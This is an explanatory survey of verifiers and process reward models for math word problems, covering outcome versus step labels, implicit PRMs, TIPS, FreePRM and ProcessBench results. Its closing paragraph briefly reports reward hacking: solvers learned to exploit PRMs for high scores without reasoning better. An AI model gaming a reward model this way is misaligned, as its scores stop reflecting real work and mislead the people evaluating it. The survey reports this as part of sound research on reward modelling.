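*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju et al., 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of 8,500 grade-school problems that take two to eight steps. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers labelled each solution only by whether its final answer was correct. They trained a second model, the *verifier*, to predict this label. Having the verifier pick one of 100 solutions to a new problem helped about as much as making the first model 30 times larger.

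A verifier can make one prediction at the end of a solution or one after every token (a word or piece of a word). The verifier that predicted after every token learned more slowly but ended up better. Cobbe and colleagues suspect that it had to evaluate the reasoning throughout, while the one that predicted only at the end could memorise right answers. They also found signs of shallow checking. A small verifier worked well with a large solver, and results got worse when the verifier chose among more than 400 solutions, probably because it gave high scores to some wrong solutions in such a large pool.

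### Correct steps and promising steps

Training a verifier to predict the solution's label at every token uses the instance-level loss. Under this loss, the best prediction for a prefix is the share of solutions starting with it that reach the right answer. This chance of success is not a reliable measure of whether the latest step is correct. A correct first step on a very hard problem may leave a 5% chance of success. After an arithmetic slip on an easy problem, the solver may still have a 20% chance, because it sometimes corrects the error.

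*Monte Carlo labelling*, the usual automatic substitute for human step labels, mixes up the two. A model writes several continuations from each step, and the common "hard" rule counts the step as right if any of them reaches the right answer. With eight continuations, this rule would mark the slip as right 83% of the time and the flawless step as wrong 66% of the time.

The chance of success is more useful than correctness for deciding which partial solution to continue. The method in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (Feng, Kong and colleagues, 2024) generates many solutions in parallel and, after each step, drops unpromising ones and copies promising ones. A step's weight is proportional to the square root of the ratio of the chance of success after the step to the chance before it, so a step that raises the chance from 25% to 36% gets a factor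 of 1.2. Someone who wants to show a student where a solution went wrong needs to know whether each step is correct.

### What human step labels add

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) asked people to mark the first major mistake in solutions to GSM8K problems. The position of that mistake determines the label of every prefix. They also trained an *outcome reward model* (ORM), which predicts after each step whether the final answer will be right.

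On 162 solutions set aside for testing, the ORM's predictions agreed with 77% of the outcome labels, the kind it was trained on, but with 85% of the human step labels. Part of the reason may be that the first steps of a wrong solution are often correct. If the first mistake comes in step 4, the outcome label still marks the first three prefixes as wrong. But the pattern was similar for last steps alone, so this can't be the whole explanation. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising correct steps is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

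Among solutions with the right answer, 19.8% of those from a solver trained directly on final answers contained a wrong step, compared with 11.4% for a solver that imitated human solutions. The two solvers gave wrong answers about equally often. When the ORM was used to select solutions, training the solver on the ORM's scores instead of on final answers reduced this share from 12.4% to 5.5%. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed.

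Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for human step labels on MATH, a set of harder competition problems. They collected 800,000 labels and trained a *process reward model* (PRM), which scores each step. A solution's score is the product of its steps' probabilities of being correct, which is the noisy-or rule with errors as positives. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gave the right answer on 78.2% of the test problems. On exams too recent to be in the training data, this method solved 72.9% of the problems, compared with 63.8% for an ORM and 61.3% for a majority vote.

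The two models had trained on different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a fairer test at a smaller scale. They trained both kinds of model on the same solutions, using the large PRM instead of human annotators to label them. The models trained on step labels still did better at every amount of data. Both kinds of label give the same information about a correct solution. Both also show that a wrong solution contains a mistake, but only step labels show where the first one is. If the first mistake is equally likely to be in any of eight steps, its location adds three bits of information.

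*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* suggests that such gaps come from the algorithms rather than the outcome labels, but its argument assumes data coverage that text usually lacks.

### Step scores from two language models

Yuan, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels*, get step scores from outcome labels by choosing a special form for the reward. They take a fixed reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and a second language model $\pi$ that changes during training. A solution $u$ with steps $u_1, \dots, u_H$ gets the reward

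$$r(u) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(u)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)},$$

where $\beta$ is a positive number. Training raises this reward for solutions with right answers and lowers it for the others. Yuan and colleagues call the result an *implicit PRM*.

Language models write from left to right, so the probability of a solution is the product of the probabilities of its steps. The logarithm turns the product into a sum, which one can stop after any step $h$:

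$$q_h = \sum_{i=1}^{h} \beta \log \frac{\pi(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(u_i \mid u_1,\dots,u_{i-1})}.$$

The value after step $h$ is $q_h$, and the step's reward is $q_h - q_{h-1}$, as in RUDDER. These values satisfy

$$q_h = \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}\big[e^{r(u)/\beta} \mid u_1,\dots,u_h\big],$$

where the average is over all the ways in which the reference model might continue. To see why, note that $e^{r(u)/\beta}$ is the ratio $\pi(u)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(u)$. Weighting each continuation by its probability under the reference model cancels that probability in the denominator. What remains is the sum of $\pi$'s probabilities for all continuations, which is 1, times the ratio for the first $h$ steps.

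Take a three-step solution with $\beta = 1$:

| Step | Probability under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ | Probability under $\pi$ | Step reward | Value $q_h$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | −1.61 | −0.96 |

The large negative reward points to step 3. Suppose there is only one other possible third step, with probability 0.5 under $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and 0.9 under $\pi$. That step would bring the total to 1.24. The value after step 2, 0.65, lies between the average of the two possible totals (0.14) and the best one (1.24).

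Yuan and colleagues prove that this always holds. With the rewards held fixed, $q_h$ approaches the average total of the continuations when $\beta$ is large and the best total when $\beta$ is small. They used $\beta = 0.05$, for which totals of −0.96 and 1.24 would give a value of 1.21, close to the best total. The two bounds correspond to two ways of scoring a step by Monte Carlo, using either the share of continuations that succeed or the best continuation. They argue that the share is too pessimistic when the solver is weak and the best case is too optimistic, so a value in between may be more accurate.

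The formula holds for any two language models, even untrained ones, so it can't show that the step scores are right. It only picks one of the many ways to split the total, and that choice depends on the rewards of all possible continuations, almost none of which are in the training data.

In the experiments, three language models of different strengths each wrote 4, 16 or 64 solutions per MATH problem, and the reward model chose the solution whose worst step had the highest reward. With the best of four training losses, the chosen solution was correct 50.4% of the time, compared with 47.8% for a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same solutions. The version that needed the least computation reached 48.4% and used 38.8 times less than the Monte Carlo method, including data collection. But the choice of loss mattered a lot. The worst of the four reached 45.7%, no better than the 45.8%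 from using the reference model's own probabilities as scores, without any reward training.

### Choosing solutions and finding mistakes

A reward model can choose good solutions without locating mistakes. Step scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 have the same minimum and product as 0.2, 0.9 and 0.9, so the solution ranks the same under either set, but the lowest score is on the second step in one and the first step in the other.

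ProcessBench tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. It contains 3,400 solutions to problems ranging from grade school to olympiad level, and experts marked the first error in each, if there was one. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the share of wrong solutions in which the model finds exactly the first error and the share of correct solutions in which it reports no error, so it is low if either share is low. *FreePRM* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels recognised 95% of the correct solutions to the hardest problems but found the first error in only 4% of the wrong ones, for an F1 of 7.7.

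Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, trained implicit PRMs from a language model with 4 billion parameters. The F1 on ProcessBench was 26.7 with 3,200 outcome-labelled solutions and 41.5 with 197,000. The same language model scored 63.8 without any of this training when asked to check each step in writing. The implicit PRMs may score low partly because ProcessBench tests only whether a step is correct, which can differ from how likely it is to lead to a correct final answer.

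PRMs differ much less in how well they choose solutions. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) tested many PRMs on choosing among eight solutions to each problem. A PRM trained on Monte Carlo labels and one trained on human labels both found a right answer 60.4% of the time, although Sun and colleagues give their F1 scores on ProcessBench as 31.5 and 56.5. Implicit PRMs reached 60.0 to 60.1%. Perfect choices would have reached only 69.1%, so a better PRM had little room to stand out.

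### Rewarding only the verdict

Fan and colleagues use outcome labels differently in their proposed method, TIPS (Thinking-Induced Process Supervision). A language model reads a solution, writes out its reasoning about each step, labels each step right or wrong, and then judges the answer. It receives a reward of 1 if that judgment is right and 0 otherwise, regardless of the step labels.

The model checks each solution several times, and training compares each attempt's reward with the group's average. If three of four attempts reach the right verdict, the average is 0.75, so those three score +0.25 and the fourth scores −0.75. The score applies to everything in the attempt, including the step labels. An attempt that catches a real mistake is more likely to reach the right verdict, so training should favour careful checking.

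They applied TIPS to two 4-billion-parameter models, an "instruct" version and a "thinking" version that writes longer reasoning:

| Model | Labels used for this training | ProcessBench F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit PRM | 197,000 outcomes | 41.5 |
| PRM with Monte Carlo step labels | outcomes of many continuations | 61.7 |
| Instruct model, untrained | none | 63.8 |
| Instruct model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 77.7 |
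| Thinking model, untrained | none | 60.3 |
| Thinking model with TIPS | 3,200 outcomes | 85.2 |

A right-or-wrong label contains at most one bit, so 3,200 of them contain at most 400 bytes, far too little to teach a model what a valid algebraic step is. The models must have known most of this already, and the instructions also defined a wrong step. Outcome labels seem to have taught the models to use that knowledge more carefully.

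Two further tests support this reading. When Fan and colleagues had the instruct model output labels without written reasoning, its F1 was 47.5 and training raised it by only 0.7 points. When they trained the same model to solve problems rather than judge solutions, its F1 fell slightly to 62.8, so practice at solving problems does not explain the gain.

The explanations are less reliable than the scores suggest. Two annotators checked the TIPS-trained instruct model's output on 60 solutions. It correctly located the first error in 47, but correctly explained the error in only 38 of those.

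### When verdicts should improve step checking

Fan and colleagues also give a bound on how much the reasoning must reveal about the steps. Let $Y$ be the outcome, $\mathbf{y}$ the list of true step labels, $Z$ the written reasoning, and $S$ the model's internal representation of the problem and solution before it starts to reason. The *entropy* $H$ measures uncertainty in bits, and $H_b(\varepsilon)$ is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability $\varepsilon$, here the share of wrong verdicts. The *mutual information* $I$ between reasoning and step labels then satisfies

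$$I(Z; \mathbf{y} \mid S) \;\ge\; H(Y \mid S) \;-\; H_b(\varepsilon) \;-\; H(Y \mid \mathbf{y}, S).$$

The proof has two parts. If verdicts are usually right, the reasoning must have removed most of the uncertainty about the outcome, which gives the first two terms. Some of the information the reasoning gives about the outcome may not be about the steps, but this part is at most the last term, the uncertainty about the outcome that remains when the step labels are known.

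Suppose the two outcomes are equally likely before the model starts to reason, and 10% of verdicts are wrong. The first two terms come to $1 - 0.47 = 0.53$ bits. If the step labels determine the outcome, the reasoning must contain at least 0.53 bits about them. If even the best guess of the outcome from the step labels is wrong 20% of the time, the last term is 0.72 bits, so the right side is negative and the bound is uninformative.

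Even at its best, the bound gives no information about where the mistake is. The right side can't exceed one bit, because the outcome is a yes-or-no label. Under the any-positive rule with errors as positives, this bit only indicates whether the solution contains a mistake. Suppose half of all eight-step solutions are correct, and in the others the first error is equally likely to be in any step. The labels of the prefixes then contain 2.5 bits, of which 1.5 concern the location. Reasoning that consisted only of an accurate "right" or "wrong" would satisfy the bound without locating the mistake.

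Fan and colleagues saw something like this in an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its verdicts improved quickly, but its F1 peaked early and then fell. Multiple-instance models that predict bags accurately but score instances wrongly fail in a similar way. When the same model was first trained to imitate a stronger reasoning model, it improved on both measures, so a model probably has to check steps already before TIPS can strengthen that behavior.

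The bound does help to predict when training on verdicts will be uninformative:

- **The outcome is easy to guess.** Long solutions may nearly all contain an error, like large bags that are nearly all positive. If each step has an independent 2% chance of being wrong, only 1.8% of 200-step solutions are flawless, and the outcome has just 0.13 bits of uncertainty.
- **Verdicts stay unreliable.** If training doesn't reduce the error rate, the second term remains large.
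- **Steps don't determine the outcome.** An agent can fail because it never looked up a fact it needed, although every step it took was reasonable. No step is then a positive, and the any-positive rule fails.

Fan and colleagues tested TIPS on agents that answer questions, call software functions and talk to customers. The table shows how much training changed the percentage of episodes in which the model correctly identified the first wrong step:

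| Model | HotPotQA | GAIA | BFCL | $\tau^2$-Bench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B instruct | +0.8 | +2.4 | +0.8 | +6.0 | +2.5 |
| 4B thinking | +0.8 | +7.6 | +6.4 | +6.8 | +5.4 |
| 8B thinking | −3.2 | +17.2 | +1.6 | +2.4 | +4.5 |

On the agent benchmark, one score fell and most gains were much smaller than in mathematics, where the two 4B models improved by 13.9 and 24.9 points. This fits the prediction about steps that don't determine the outcome, but it isn't a strong test because the agent benchmark uses a different score and nobody measured how well its step labels predict success.

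### Copied labels with room for doubt

FreePRM, by Sun and colleagues, returns to copying the outcome label onto every step. Under the any-positive rule with errors as positives, the copied labels are all right if the solution is correct. If it is wrong, they are right from the first error on and wrong for every prefix before it. For a wrong solution with eight steps and a first error equally likely in any of them, 3.5 of the 8 labels are wrong on average. The label errors are one-sided, as in Blum and Kalai's reduction, but their rate isn't constant. It is highest for the early prefixes and zero for the last.

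To allow for wrong labels, the model divides its probability for each step among "right", "wrong" and a "buffer" for doubtful cases. If the copied label is "right", the buffer's probability can be added to that of "right". With probabilities of 0.2 for right, 0.3 for wrong and 0.5 for the buffer, the loss is $-\ln 0.7 = 0.36$ with the buffer and $-\ln 0.2 = 1.61$ without it. A model could avoid all loss by putting all its probability in the buffer, so training includes the buffer at random, with a chance equal to the buffer's probability. The last step has no buffer and gets three times the weight, which makes sense because its label is the most reliable.

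FreePRM reached an F1 of 53.0 on ProcessBench, compared with 28.9 for a model trained on Monte Carlo labels for the same data and 56.5 for one trained on human labels. The F1 depends heavily on the settings, so single results from this method warrant caution. With a fifth of the data, it was 28.5 without the random buffer or the extra weight on the last step, 34.3 with the random buffer, and 49.1 with both. Raising that weight from 3 to 5 lowered the F1 to 35.9. Using 40% of the data instead of 20% also lowered it, from 49.1 to 41.7.

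### Step scores without outcome labels

Gadetsky and colleagues use no labels at all. They insert a plus sign after each step of a solution up to a possible first error, and a minus sign after that step. They then use the probabilities that a language model gives to these signs. If the probabilities of a plus after three steps are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.7, the possible positions of the first error have these probabilities:

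| First error | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | 0.1 | 0.10 |
| Step 2 | 0.9 × 0.6 | 0.54 |
| Step 3 | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.3 | 0.11 |
| None | 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.7 | 0.25 |

This calculation uses the any-positive rule with errors as positives, so a solution is positive if any of its steps is an error. The language model scores several solutions in one text, so its score for each can depend on the others. A PRM learns to choose error positions that score well together.

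The unsupervised PRM had F1 scores of 58.3, 52.6, 42.7 and 39.8 on the four parts of ProcessBench, from easiest to hardest. The same 14-billion-parameter language model, scoring one solution at a time without this training, reached 49.8, 42.8, 29.4 and 26.6. In the test with eight solutions per problem, the unsupervised PRM found a correct answer 60.1% of the time, the same as the better implicit PRM.

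Knowing the right answer can mislead a verifier. For *ScalePRM* (Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues, 2025), a language model checked every solution 16 times without seeing the right answer, and a majority vote decided the label of each step. A PRM trained on these labels reached an F1 of 67.5, compared with 66.4 for labels from a verifier that saw the right answer. Rahman and colleagues explain that this verifier tended to accept flawed steps if the final answer was right and reject sound ones if it was wrong. Seeing the answer still helped on balance, since labels from a single check without it led to an F1 of 63.9.

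Gadetsky and colleagues also used their step scores to train solvers. They set a solution's return to approximately its lowest step reward instead of the sum, so adding correct but pointless steps doesn't raise the return. A 1.5-billion-parameter solver trained this way averaged about 47% on three mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43% when it was rewarded for correct final answers. Training a 7-billion-parameter solver on a PRM that had learned from human step labels collapsed within 50 updates because the solver learned to get high scores without reasoning better. Training the same solver on the unsupervised PRM ran to the end, although another solver eventually learned to exploit both PRMs.
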